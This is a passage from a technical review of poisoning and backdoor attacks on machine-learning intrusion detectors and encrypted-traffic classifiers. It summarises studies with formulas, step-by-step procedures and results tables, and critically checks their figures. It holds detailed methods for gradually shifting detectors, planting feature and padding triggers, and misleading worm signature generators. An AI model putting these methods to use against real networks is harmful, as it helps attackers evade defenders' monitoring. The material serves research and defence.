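All three detectors lost about 70% of their detections. It is unclear how many altered flows the attack required, because the researchers report only that they injected "some" of them. They also measured detection on "the poisoned samples", which suggests that the test included flows the detectors had been trained to treat as benign. If so, a nearest-neighbours classifier could label a flow benign by matching it to the same flow in its training data. Testing on altered flows that were not in the training set would show whether the detectors had learned to accept the malware's behaviour in general.

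An attacker may not need the database. When the researchers raised the same three features in an evasion test, clean detectors caught only about a third as many botnet flows as before. Poisoning is more useful when the malware's traffic has changed too little to evade detection. In the table, for example, clean detectors still caught more than 86% of the altered flows.

The attack combines feature-space poisoning with false labels, and the false labels cause the harm. Apruzzese also tested adding altered flows, correctly labelled as malicious, to the training set as a defence against evasion. Adding a tenth of them raised a random forest's detection rate for such flows from 26% to 50%.

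Inserting benign-labelled rows still differs from label flipping, because the original malicious rows keep their labels and the attacker has to outnumber them. In the earlier example of 950 malicious and 50 benign flows with nearly identical features, 450 flips made the two classes equal, because each flip removed a malicious label and added a benign one. An inserted row only adds a benign label, so the attacker would need 900. In general, equalising M malicious and B benign rows takes (M − B)/2 flips or M − B insertions. Insertion requires few rows only where the attacker can choose features that few malicious rows share, as with a new variant of malware.

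#### Choosing the features by optimisation

Kuwayama, Shimada and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Adversarial Training Data Generation Assuming Poisoning Attack*, used an algorithm to choose the feature values. They trained a linear SVM on 100 rows of traffic from honeypots at Kyoto University, half of them attacks, with 12 numerical features. The algorithm took an attack row, labelled it normal and moved it repeatedly:

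x ← x + t·u

Here *x* is the row's feature vector, *t* is the step size, and *u* is the direction that most increases the SVM's error on a separate set of rows. The algorithm retrained the SVM after each step and stopped when the error no longer rose much. An attacker would need to know the clean training data and the SVM's settings.

The SVM detected 72% of attacks when trained on clean data. It detected 70% when poisoned rows made up 10% of the training set, 66% at 20% and 53% at 30%, but only 7% at 33.3%. At 33.3%, the training set contained 50 poisoned rows and 50 real attack rows. Inserting 50 copies of attack rows with false labels would also have equalised the classes, so the optimisation may have gained the attacker little. The researchers did not test such unoptimised copies for comparison.

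### Moving the boundary in small steps

Some detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and report whatever deviates from it. If the operator keeps retraining such a detector on recent traffic, an attacker can gradually widen the range of traffic it classifies as normal.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied poisoning attacks on a detector that uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns in which traffic volumes on a network's links usually rise and fall together. The detector raises an alarm when the current volumes do not fit those patterns. An attacker who plans to flood a target can send junk traffic along the same route beforehand. The extra variation shifts the learned patterns towards that route, so the later flood fits them better.

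A sudden burst of junk traffic could itself trigger an alarm, so in the "boiling frog" version the attacker starts with a small amount and increases it each week. Each increase is small relative to the traffic the model has already learned from. Raising the volume by 5% a week for three weeks can give the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. This attacker sends real traffic instead of editing rows of training data, but the same gradual approach works in feature space.

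#### Chronic poisoning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, applied it to classifiers trained on both normal and malicious rows. Their attacker knows the training data and can see how the current model classifies an input, but cannot change existing rows or labels. At every retraining, the attacker adds new rows in four steps:

1. Divide the normal rows into random batches and find the points on the outer edge of each batch. For each point, calculate the direction *n* that leads out of the normal data fastest.
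2. Move the point in that direction until the current model judges it abnormal, then step back and continue with smaller steps.
3. Keep the positions that are close to the decision boundary but that the model still judges normal.
4. Add these rows to the training set as normal, let the operator retrain, and repeat the process against the new model.

The second step follows a simple update rule. If xᵢ is the point's current position and λᵢ the size of the step, then:

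- if the model judges xᵢ normal, xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + λᵢn and λᵢ₊₁ = λᵢ
- if the model judges xᵢ abnormal, xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − λᵢn and λᵢ₊₁ = λᵢ/3

Suppose the boundary is 1.05 units from the starting point and the first step is 0.3. The point moves to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, then to 1.2, which the model classifies as abnormal. It returns to 0.9 and continues in steps of 0.1 to 1.0 and then 1.1, which is also classified as abnormal. It then returns to 1.0 and continues in steps of 0.033.

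A simplified detector shows how far small steps can lead. Suppose it accepts every row within a distance *r* of the average training row. If the attacker adds *k* rows at the edge of that region, all in the same direction, to *n* existing rows, the average moves by:

r × k/(n + k)

If the attacker adds 7% more rows each round, the average moves by 6.5% of *r* each time. After 15 rounds it has moved by 98% of *r*, almost to the original edge, although the detector accepted every inserted row.

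Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds of the attack against six types of model, with a poisoning ratio of 7%. KDDCUP99 is a long-established benchmark with 41 features per row, and NSL-KDD is a revised version of it. The researchers drew 6,472 training rows, including 2,000 normal ones, from each of these two datasets. The third dataset, Kyoto 2006+, has 24 features and comes from honeypots and ordinary servers at Kyoto University. The table gives accuracy before the attack and after the last round, on evaluation rows drawn from the same data as the training rows.

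| Model | KDDCUP99 | NSL-KDD | Kyoto 2006+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 92.6% → 36.8% | 89.0% → 61.6% | 95.4% → 57.0% |
| Logistic regression | 97.9% → 81.2% | 85.4% → 73.2% | 98.3% → 54.2% |
| Linear SVM | 98.1% → 72.8% | 95.8% → 68.8% | 98.9% → 53.8% |
| RBF SVM | 98.1% → 74.6% | 95.8% → 60.6% | 98.2% → 53.6% |
| Polynomial SVM | 92.9% → 39.9% | 89.2% → 39.0% | 93.2% → 41.3% |
| Sigmoid SVM | 96.4% → 70.1% | 95.1% → 52.1% | 97.3% → 47.9% |

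In the first two datasets, 29% of the evaluation rows were normal, so a detector that labeled every row normal would be 29% accurate. The polynomial SVM's accuracy came close to that. If it still classified every normal row of KDDCUP99 correctly, it detected only about 15% of the attacks. Accuracy often declined slowly at first. After five rounds, logistic regression was still 93% accurate on KDDCUP99, and its accuracy on NSL-KDD had risen by almost three percentage points.

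The 7% ratio applies to each round, and the inserted rows accumulate, so the attack needed far more than 7% of the data. If Li and colleagues measured the ratio against the original normal rows of KDDCUP99, about a quarter of the final training set was poison. If they measured it against the whole training set as it grew, the share was nearly two-thirds. Against a published SVM-based detector, rows placed near the boundary reduced detection more than randomly generated rows that the detector also accepted as normal.

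The attack also depends on how the operator labels new data. If the operator uses the current model's predictions as labels, the inserted rows are automatically labeled normal. An analyst might label some of them malicious, but would have no recorded traffic to check, because the attacker calculated the rows rather than extracting them from traffic.

### False readings in industrial plants

In an industrial plant, a detector's features can be sensor readings. An attacker who controls a sensor can write part of each row of training data without access to the database. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied such an attacker in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. The attacker might want to report a low water level in a full tank so that the plant keeps filling it.

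The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress recent readings and reconstruct them. It raises an alert when the difference between the real and reconstructed readings stays above a threshold for a set time. The operator retrains it only on new readings that raised no alert, so poisoned readings can corrupt the detector only if they don't trigger an alert first.

In the simpler method, interpolation, the attacker starts from a normal signal and tries one halfway between it and the planned attack signal. If that would raise an alert, the attacker tries a smaller change. If not, the signal enters the training data, and the attacker takes the next step from there, until the attack itself raises no alert. The second method, back-gradient optimisation, traces the training process backwards to estimate how each change in the poison would affect the trained model.

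Kravchik and colleagues tested both methods on recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. They recreated seven attacks and varied how many readings the detector examined at once, from 2 to 30. Interpolation concealed the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, using 1 to 39 poisoned stretches of signal, and back-gradient optimisation concealed it in 20. Longer inputs usually required more poison.

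Recordings cannot show how a working plant reacts to a false reading, so the researchers also attacked a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. When its controllers received a false reading, they opened or closed valves, which changed other readings and could shut the plant down too early. The attacker needed one extra model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. With both models, interpolation worked in all four scenarios after 4 to 11 poisoned stretches. In three scenarios, alerts fell from 276, 73 and 133 to zero. In the fourth, they fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help the operator.

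The attacker in these experiments knew the detector's design and settings. In further tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues calculated the poison for one model and used it against another. In the table of results, back-gradient poison worked on the attacker's own model in 16 settings. In 13 of these it also worked on a detector trained with a second optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training), and in nine on a detector trained with a third. The paper gives these success rates as 40% and 28%, apparently because it counts each of the 16 settings twice. The correct rates would be 81% and 56%. Against a convolutional network, a different type of model, the poison did not hide the attack in any of the 70 settings, although it reduced the reconstruction error by a similar amount.

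### Backdoors in flow features

Gradual attacks change how the model treats a whole region of inputs. A backdoor changes its response only to inputs that carry a trigger, which in feature space can be a chosen value for one or more features. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes how an attacker builds the poisoned rows. The attacker copies a clean row, inserts the trigger into the chosen features, and gives the row the label that the model should learn. If J is the set of trigger features and τⱼ the value chosen for feature *j*, the new row is:

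- x̃ⱼ = τⱼ for every feature *j* in J
- x̃ⱼ = xⱼ for every other feature

Spelter and colleagues tested how few rows this takes. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and poisoned between 0.0005% and 1% of the training data. They studied four types of attack traffic: botnets, password guessing by brute force, and floods from one or from many machines. For brute force, their results were:

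| Share of training rows poisoned | Poisoned rows per million | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% |
| 0.010% | 100 | 100% |

For brute force, the 0.001% of poisoned data in the paper's summary is too little for a reliable backdoor. A reliable one took 20 to 50 poisoned rows per million, which is still very few. At that rate, an attacker would need 200 to 500 rows in a training set of ten million.

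#### Timing and packet rates

When the trigger was a timing feature, the success rate averaged over the four types of attack was close to its maximum at very low poisoning rates. These features include the longest gap between packets and the sum of the gaps between packets travelling in one direction. Triggers in packet rates, such as packets per second, needed many more poisoned rows.

Combining features removed much of this difference. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned two packet rates together, the average success rate approached 100% even at the lowest poisoning levels they tested. Poisoning flow duration and the forward gap total together gave a 100% success rate for botnets and distributed floods at 0.005% poisoning, and accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%. For brute force, the same pair reached 80% at 0.002%, just above the 79% in the table.

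#### Why one feature can be enough

A neural network's first layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so an extreme value in one feature can outweigh all the others. Suppose a simple model classifies a flow as malicious if its score is above zero, and an attack flow scores 4. If the trigger raises one feature by ten units and that feature's weight is −0.5, the score falls by 5 to −1, and the model classifies the flow as benign. On clean flows, where the feature varies by only one unit, the same weight changes the score by at most 0.5.

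A network with hidden layers can avoid even that small side effect. One of its neurons can remain inactive over the normal range of the feature and respond only beyond it:

a = max(0, xⱼ − c)

If *c* is higher than any value in the clean data, the neuron outputs zero for every clean row. Training can then link the neuron to the output "benign" without reducing accuracy on those rows. The poisoned rows are the only examples above *c*, so a few of them can determine what the model learns there. A trigger within the normal range is harder to plant, because clean rows with similar values and correct labels counteract it.

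This explains how a single feature can carry a backdoor, but not why timing features work better than packet rates. Spelter and colleagues attribute the difference to what the features mean, but did not test this. Part of the difference may come from a sensitivity to single features that clean detectors also have. Using their method for locating triggers, Spelter and colleagues found that small changes to any of four unpoisoned timing features made the model give the chosen answer for at least 80% of the inputs tested. This sensitivity cannot explain the whole effect, because the brute-force backdoor became much more successful as the number of poisoned rows grew.

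### Rows that no traffic could produce

The main objection to feature-space experiments is that an edited row may not match anything real traffic could produce. In the earlier example, a row's mean packet size contradicted its total. The features in these backdoor experiments have similar constraints. The gaps between forward packets cannot add up to more than the flow's duration, and the overall packet rate must equal the sum of the rates in the two directions.

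Such contradictions may make backdoors look easier to plant than they are. If no clean row has gaps that add up to more than its duration, that combination clearly distinguishes the poisoned rows, and a model could learn it from very few examples. A trigger that could occur in real traffic would look more like clean rows and might require more poisoned examples.

A poisoned record can be impossible even when each feature has a valid value. Kuwayama and colleagues kept rates between 0 and 1 and rounded counts to whole numbers, but one of their published rows lists one recent connection to the same destination and a 97% share of such connections using the same service. With one connection, the share can only be 0% or 100%. Apruzzese more carefully recalculated dependent features, such as bytes per second, after each change. But the smallest combined change in the thesis adds one packet and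 only one byte to a flow, although even an empty packet has a header of at least 20 bytes.

An attacker who can write to the training set can add poisoned rows without generating real traffic, but needs real traffic to exploit them. If no sequence of packets can produce the trigger, or feature values within the region the model has learned to accept, the poisoned model will never receive the inputs it gets wrong. The attacks on industrial sensors largely avoid this problem because the false readings are themselves the detector's input. For network traffic, the most direct way to test whether packets can produce the required values is to start with the packets and let the extractor compute the features.

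## Packet-level poisoning

In packet-level poisoning, the attacker changes or adds traffic but cannot set feature values directly, because the defender's software computes them.

### What the attacker can change

Severi and colleagues study an attacker who controls one or a few machines on a monitored network, whose connections may end up in the training set. This attacker can insert traffic but cannot alter or remove what other machines send. Even in its own traffic, the attacker cannot shrink data that has to reach its destination, and a receiving machine may ignore packets that break the protocol's rules, or may close the connection. The attacker is therefore limited to padding packets, adding new ones or changing their timing.

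These changes can only increase a flow's packet count and total size, but they can move an average in either direction. The five-packet flow in the earlier example has 3,180 bytes and a mean packet size of 636. If the attacker adds *k* packets of *s* bytes each, the mean becomes:

(3,180 + k·s) ÷ (5 + k)

Adding two 60-byte packets lowers the mean packet size to 471 bytes without shrinking any of the original packets. The largest packet size stays at 1,500 bytes whatever the attacker adds.

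Gaps between packets are similarly easier to lengthen than to shorten. The attacker can delay packets, which lengthens both the gaps and the whole flow. The attacker cannot make another machine answer sooner, but can split a long gap in two by sending an extra packet in the middle of it.

The attacker does not assign the labels but may know how the defender does. For example, if the defender labels everything a honeypot receives as malicious, anyone can add examples to the malicious class by sending the honeypot traffic. Researchers showed in 2006 how damaging this can be.

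### Misleading worm signature generators

A worm is a program that spreads between computers by exploiting a software flaw. Analysts could not write signatures fast enough to stop new worms, so researchers built systems that automatically extract signatures from suspicious traffic. One of these, Polygraph, was designed for worms that rewrite most of their bytes in every copy. A few bytes must stay the same for the exploit to work, and a good signature consists of those bytes.

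Polygraph keeps one pool of suspicious flows and one of innocuous flows. It looks for tokens, which are strings of bytes that recur in the suspicious pool, and combines them into three types of signature:

- A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains all of its tokens.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score and matches a flow if the scores of the tokens in it add up to more than a threshold.

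#### A fake flow for every worm flow

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes the attack that NIST counts as the first known case of poisoning. Whenever the worm attacks a machine, it also sends that machine a harmless fake flow. A honeypot stores both flows as suspicious, as does a system that detects port scans and then distrusts everything the scanning machine sends.

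The fake flow shares some random strings with the copy of the worm that sent it, but lacks the bytes that the exploit needs. Polygraph tries to separate worms from noise by grouping similar flows. At each step it merges the two groups whose shared tokens match the fewest innocuous flows. If one byte matches an innocuous flow by chance with probability *p*, then *m* independent bytes all match with probability pᵐ, so a longer set of shared bytes is less likely to match. The attacker gives each worm flow more bytes in common with its fake than with other worm flows. Polygraph then pairs each worm flow with its fake and produces signatures from the random strings. The next copy of the worm contains different random strings, so those signatures miss it.

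Bayes signatures require another trick, because each random string occurs in too few flows to become a token. Polygraph scores a token as follows:

score = log (share of suspicious flows with the token ÷ share of innocuous flows with the token)

In the experiments, the exploit's fixed bytes appeared in 7 of 100,459 normal flows. If half of the suspicious flows are worms, those bytes score about 8.9, using natural logarithms. The attacker picks a longer string that occurs in, say, 12% of normal traffic, such as text that a particular browser adds to its requests, and puts overlapping fragments of it into the fake flows. Each fragment scores only about 1.4, but a normal flow that contains the whole string contains every fragment, and seven fragments add up to about 10, more than the score of the worm's bytes. If the threshold is low enough to catch the worm, the detector will also block about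 12% of normal traffic.

When Perdisci and colleagues used ten worm flows and ten fakes, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also matched 11.7% of the innocuous flows. In further tests with two sets of strings, they counted how often the attack made each type of signature useless. They considered a Bayes signature useless if it matched more than 1% of innocuous flows.

| Signature type | Set 1, one fake per worm flow | Set 1, two fakes | Set 2, one fake | Set 2, two fakes |
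|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73% | 89% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60% | 73% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44% | 62% | 20% | 85% |

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could work with a suspicious pool that was 80% noise. One fake per worm flow made the pool 50% noise, which was often enough to spoil a single type of signature. But it spoiled all three types at once in fewer than half of the runs, so an operator who generated all three would usually have had at least one that worked. Two fakes per worm flow, or 67% noise, worked more reliably. The researchers ran these tests on their own reconstruction of Polygraph because the original software was not public.

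#### Misleading flows with correct labels

The fake flows are harmless, so they do not belong in the suspicious pool. Newsome, Karp and Song point out in *Paragraph* (2006) that a more careful first stage would keep them out. The defender can run the vulnerable program under close monitoring and store a flow as suspicious only if it takes over the program. The researchers, who had designed Polygraph, then showed that an attacker could defeat Polygraph even if every label was correct.

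In their attack, every suspicious flow is a real worm flow, but the worm adds strings that it does not need. Suppose it has α such strings and includes each one in a copy with probability *p*. After *s* samples, a conjunction signature still requires the strings that all the samples happen to share, which number αpˢ on average. A new copy escapes if it lacks any of them. The signature therefore misses about this share of new copies:

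F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and *p* = 0.995, the signature misses 85% of new copies after ten samples, 70% after 100 and 15% after 500. Results from experiments with a real exploit against a web server closely matched the formula.

A more aggressive worm starts with all 400 strings in every copy, so the signature requires all 400. As soon as the defender publishes that signature, the worm leaves out one string and evades detection until the next update, then leaves out another. The defender needs 400 samples to produce a correct signature. The attacker has to notice each update, but loses little by reacting late.

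Newsome and colleagues calculated how many machines a worm would infect during the delay. They assumed a million vulnerable machines and a learner that monitors 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. A worm that scans addresses at random infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines for each sample the learner receives. If the learner needs five samples to produce a correct signature, the worm infects 1 − 0.999⁵ of the machines, or 0.5%. If it needs 400 samples, the worm infects 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%. The calculation assumes that every update reaches all machines instantly, which favours the defender.

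Unneeded strings do not defeat a Bayes signature so easily, because they only raise the worm's score. The attacker can instead take strings that occur together in one kind of legitimate traffic and put only some of them in each copy of the worm. Suppose there are ten such strings, each in 5% of innocuous flows, and each copy of the worm contains three chosen at random. Each string is then six times as common in worm flows as in innocuous ones. A legitimate flow with all ten has seven more than the worm, which multiplies its odds of being classified as a worm by 6⁷, or about 280,000. The exploit's own bytes multiply the worm's odds by only about 14,000, if those bytes are as rare as in the data of Perdisci and colleagues, so the legitimate flow scores higher than the worm. The operator has to either miss every copy or block that kind of legitimate traffic, and collecting more samples does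 not help.

An attacker can prepare this attack before finding a flaw to exploit, by sending harmless requests that contain the chosen strings and waiting for them to enter the innocuous pool. Polygraph's designers suggested using old traffic for that pool so that it could not contain a new worm, but this does not protect against strings planted in advance.

Attackers can also lead a signature generator to learn signatures that match benign traffic. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, describes how Chung and Mok did this to another generator, Autograph. They called the method an "allergy attack".

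### Padding encrypted traffic

Signature generators read packet contents. Encryption hides those contents, so classifiers of encrypted traffic have less information to use. *SoK* (2025), a review of such classifiers, says that a model can learn only the length of a ciphertext under TLS 1.3, a widely used encryption standard. An attacker can change that length by padding.

In a padding backdoor, the attacker adds meaningless bytes to the packets of some training flows so that the model associates the resulting pattern of packet sizes with a chosen class. The attacker later pads other traffic in the same way, and the recipient discards the extra bytes. *Backdoor Poisoning of Encrypted Traffic Classifiers* (2022), by Holodnak, Brown and colleagues, studies backdoors in these classifiers. Chathoth and Lee describe an attacker with access to both the traffic and the feature extractor. Such an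 attacker could check how each change in padding affects the features.

#### A generator that chooses the padding

*TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) tailors the padding to each flow. It targets classifiers that identify which application, such as Netflix or Facebook chat, produced encrypted traffic. Some of these classifiers take the sizes of 256 consecutive packets as input. The attacker trains a second neural network, the generator, to set how many bytes to add to each packet.

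The generator reads the sizes of the current 256 packets and the 256 before them, and outputs a number for each packet. The attacker rounds it to a whole number of bytes and replaces negative values with zero, because removing bytes would destroy data. If xᵢ is a packet's original size, mᵢ the padding and *v* the largest size the network allows, the new size is:

x̂ᵢ = min(xᵢ + mᵢ, v)

The experiments set *v* to 1,514 bytes, a common maximum packet size that includes the Ethernet header. A packet already that long cannot take padding, so the generator has to make its changes elsewhere.

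The two networks train in turn. The classifier trains on clean flows with their correct labels and on padded flows with the label that the attacker wants. The generator then adjusts its padding to reduce:

(classifier's error in giving x̂ the attacker's label) + λ × (magnitude of m)

The first part rewards padding that produces the attacker's label, the second keeps the padding small, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. As training continues, the generator learns to make changes that the classifier can recognise, and the classifier becomes more sensitive to them.

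Ning and colleagues used a public dataset with 1,000 samples from each of ten applications. For each target application, they padded and relabelled 20% of the samples from the other nine, or about 18% of all samples. They compared the generator with two fixed triggers, one a wave-shaped pattern of padding and the other a run of full-size packets at the end of the sample. The table gives results for a convolutional classifier and a recurrent one.

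| Trigger | Extra traffic | ASR, convolutional | ASR, recurrent | Clean accuracy, convolutional | Clean accuracy, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.02% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| Wave pattern | 40.6% | 62.1% | 55.5% | 94.7% | 91.8% |
| Full-size packets | 9.2% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 96.6% | 95.2% |

The generator added at most one byte to any packet in the example the researchers examined. If packets average 500 bytes, an overhead of 0.02% is one extra byte for every ten packets. The run of full-size packets did so badly partly because the classifier receives a random slice of the traffic, and that slice can leave out a trigger at the end. The generator's changes are spread over the whole sample, so any slice contains some of them.

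The near-perfect success rates may be somewhat inflated. The dataset had 200,032 packets, but 10,000 samples of 256 packets contain 2.56 million, so each packet must appear in about 13 samples on average. The researchers sliced the traffic into samples before dividing them between training and testing, so many test samples probably shared packets with training samples. This would make both the clean accuracy and the success rate higher than on new traffic. *SoK* reports a similar weakness in the wider field, where classifiers that do well on test data fail in real use.

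A larger limitation is that the attacker in *TrojanFlow* trains the classifier and supplies it to the victim, who only checks its accuracy before using it. Ning and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many users lack the resources to train a large network and rely on outside services or public models. Severi and colleagues instead study an attacker who can tamper with the training data but controls no other part of training. An attacker who supplies the model has much more power, because they choose the labels, see how the classifier responds to each change in padding and decide when training ends. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to distinguish a 612-byte packet from a 613-byte one, but the attacker trained this one to do so. The experiments did not include a victim who trains a separate classifier on the padded flows, so they do not show whether such small changes could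 plant a backdoor through the training data alone.

*Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification* (Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that also fits the trigger to the input. It searches for good trigger values and positions by repeatedly combining the best candidates found so far. The attacker participates in federated learning and sends manipulated model updates to the server, so this attack again requires more than the ability to send traffic.

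### Extra packets from one device

Chathoth and Lee tested a weaker attacker, who contributes only benign traffic and controls neither the training nor the labels. Their attack, PCAP-Backdoor, is named after the PCAP format for stored packet captures.

The attacker starts with a capture of benign traffic from one device. A program inserts short bursts of extra packets, all the same length, after randomly selected packets. The extra packets resemble the device's own but go to an address the attacker chooses. If the selected packet belongs to a two-way exchange, the program also writes replies to the extra packets. Otherwise it inserts only as many as fit before the next real packet. Careless insertions would make the packet sequence invalid and cause warnings in Wireshark, a widely used program for inspecting captures. Chathoth and Lee adjusted the headers to avoid this, and Wireshark showed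 no warnings for the example they give.

The bursts take effect through the detector's 115 running statistics. Suppose one of these is the mean size of a device's recent packets, and the last ten packets average 500 bytes. A burst of three 100-byte packets lowers the mean to 408 bytes. The next real packet gets a row with this lower mean, although the attacker has not changed that packet. The burst also changes statistics on the time between packets.

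The victim adds malicious traffic from trusted sources, which contains no bursts, and trains the detector on the combined data. The shifted statistics therefore appear only in benign rows, and the detector can learn to treat them as evidence that traffic is benign. The attacker later inserts the same bursts into malicious traffic. If the learned evidence outweighs the signs of an attack, the detector classifies that traffic as benign.

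#### Success by type of attack

Chathoth and Lee used captures from two networks: an industrial control system that drives a simulated pump, and a group of nine connected devices. Their detector was a neural network. The table gives the attack success rate when 2% of the training data came from the edited capture.

| Network | Type of malicious traffic | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Flooding with Modbus messages (an industrial protocol) | 98% |
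| Industrial | Flooding with ICMP messages (used for network diagnostics) | 97% |
| Industrial | Flooding with TCP connection requests | 82% |
| Industrial | Interception between two machines | 78% |
| Connected devices | Attack on ARP, which links network addresses to hardware | 98% |
| Connected devices | Wiretapping | 95% |
| Connected devices | Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 92% |
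| Connected devices | Mirai botnet | 39% |

When one detector had to recognise several types of attack, the poisoning's success rate was 85% on the industrial network and 72% on the connected devices. For detectors that also named the type of attack, the rates were 87% and 84%. According to the paper's summary, poisoning 1% or less of the training data is enough, but the rates in the table are all for 2%. In tests with shares from 0.5% to 10%, success did not rise in proportion to the amount of poison.

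Most of the experiments used edited traffic from a single device, but the bursts also worked when the researchers inserted them into malicious traffic from other devices. The detector had evidently learned something about the bursts themselves, or the bursts made malicious traffic look more normal.

Only the first of these would be a backdoor. Chathoth and Lee show that the poisoned detector recognises malicious traffic without bursts. They do not report how often a clean detector misses malicious traffic that contains bursts, so it is unknown how much of the attack's success comes from poisoning.

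#### Why Mirai was harder

Chathoth and Lee suggest that the attack did badly on Mirai because the dataset is small and comes from many devices, each of which contributes few packets. Poisoning 2% of a small dataset produces few poisoned examples, and editing only one device's traffic produces even fewer. The 39% in the table comes from editing the traffic of all the devices, which worked better than editing the traffic of one.

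Shortening the delay between the extra packets also raised the success rate on Mirai. This suggests that the trigger was too weak as well as too rare, since the same number of packets affects timing statistics more when they arrive closer together. The researchers only presume that the size of the dataset played a role. Repeating the attack on another dataset cut down to the size of Mirai's would test this.

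#### Burst length and features

Longer bursts made the attack more successful, as expected if it works by shifting running statistics, but they also add traffic that a defender could notice. Changing the port numbers of the extra packets made little difference. Many of the statistics cover all traffic from one address, so they respond to an extra packet whatever its port.

To see which features the attack depends on, Chathoth and Lee trained detectors for the fuzzing data on four sets of features: packet-size statistics, jitter statistics (variation in the spacing of packets), statistics for traffic between particular pairs of addresses and ports, and all 115 features together. With bursts of three packets, the success rate was high for all four sets and highest for packet size. Spelter and colleagues had found timing features especially easy to poison. The two results do not conflict, because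 Spelter and colleagues set feature values directly, whereas Chathoth and Lee's extra packets all have the same length and so shift the size statistics in a consistent direction. Which features are most vulnerable probably depends on the trigger as much as on the detector.

The attack also worked on networks with different numbers of layers and on convolutional networks, this time with 10% of the training data from the edited capture. All of these detectors remained at least 99% accurate on traffic without bursts, so an operator who checked only this accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

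### Sending traffic and editing a capture

Chathoth and Lee used a program to write their bursts into stored captures, both for training and for testing the backdoor, rather than sending them over a network. This still counts as packet-level poisoning because the detector's extractor computed every feature from packets. However, editing a capture file allows changes that an attacker could not make by sending traffic.

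The program that inserts the bursts reads ahead in the capture to find out whether a reply follows and how much time remains before the next packet. An attacker sending live traffic would have to predict both, or control the device closely enough to schedule its traffic. The program can also set the exact time of every packet, while a real network adds its own delays. The improvement on Mirai with shorter delays suggests that these timing differences could matter.

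Someone editing recorded traffic can also write both sides of a conversation, but on a real network another machine has to send the replies. The attacker could arrange that in this attack, because the extra packets go to an address the attacker chooses and might control. If they went to someone else's server, it might reply differently or not at all, and a firewall might drop them on the way.

Finally, the traffic in a stored capture does not react to packets added to it. On a busy link, extra traffic can delay the real packets around it, which changes the statistics that the attacker wants to set. The water treatment recordings that Kravchik and colleagues used had the same limitation.

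During training, the attacker may only need to edit the capture file. A defender who downloads public captures or accepts them from a partner may never see the original network, and Chathoth and Lee assume such a victim. To use the backdoor, however, the attacker must send the malicious traffic and its bursts across the victim's network, where the bursts must produce nearly the same statistics as in the edited file.

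The other attacks differ in how directly they would carry over to a real network. The worm attacks depend on the bytes within a flow, which network delays do not change. The experiments in *TrojanFlow* added the padding to lists of packet sizes instead of real packets. A sender could add the same bytes to real packets, but a one-byte change is easily lost. For example, some encryption methods round a message's length up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which could erase the difference if the attacker pads the data before encrypting it.

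A direct test would be to send the padded or added packets from a real device, capture them where the detector monitors the network, and compare their features with those from the edited file. Running the same traffic through the poisoned detector would then show how well the backdoor still works.

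## Turning chosen feature values into real traffic

An attacker may know which feature values would plant a backdoor but can only send traffic, not write rows in the training data. The attacker must then find packets that the defender's extractor will turn into those values. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a solution requires. The paper is about evasion, but an attacker who plants a backdoor through traffic faces the problem twice, first when poisoning the training data and again when using the trigger.

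### From features back to packets

An extractor is a function φ that turns traffic *z* into a feature vector *x* = φ(*z*), and it can rarely be reversed. Different traffic can produce the same feature vector. The five-packet flow in the earlier example has the same packet count, total, mean and minimum as a flow with packets of 60, 500, 700, 900 and 1,020 bytes. There are also feature vectors that no traffic could produce. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a flow that uses UDP but has TCP flags, which are control markers that exist only in TCP.

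Features also change together. If *T* is the attacker's change to the traffic and δ the change in features that the attacker wants, the extractor returns:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features. They can help or hurt the attack, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance.

Suppose a row summarises 30 seconds of one machine's traffic. The machine made eight connections of between 300 and 4,000 bytes, 12,000 bytes in total, and the attacker wants a total of 32,000. One extra connection of 20,000 bytes would reach that total, but it would also raise the number of connections to nine and the largest connection to 20,000 bytes. It would add at least 14 packets, because a full-size packet carries about 1,460 bytes of data. Twenty extra connections of 1,000 bytes would leave the largest at 4,000 but raise the count to 28. No extra connection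 can raise the smallest connection size above 300 bytes. An attacker who can only add connections can therefore increase counts, totals and maximums and decrease minimums, but cannot move any of them in the opposite direction.

### Conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that an altered object must meet. Applied to network traffic, they mean roughly this:

- The attacker must be able to make the change, which for someone who controls one machine means adding, padding or delaying traffic.
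- The traffic must still do its job. An infected computer, for example, still has to reach the server that controls it.
- The result must look plausible to an analyst who inspects it by hand.
- The change must survive any processing that the defender applies before the model sees the data.

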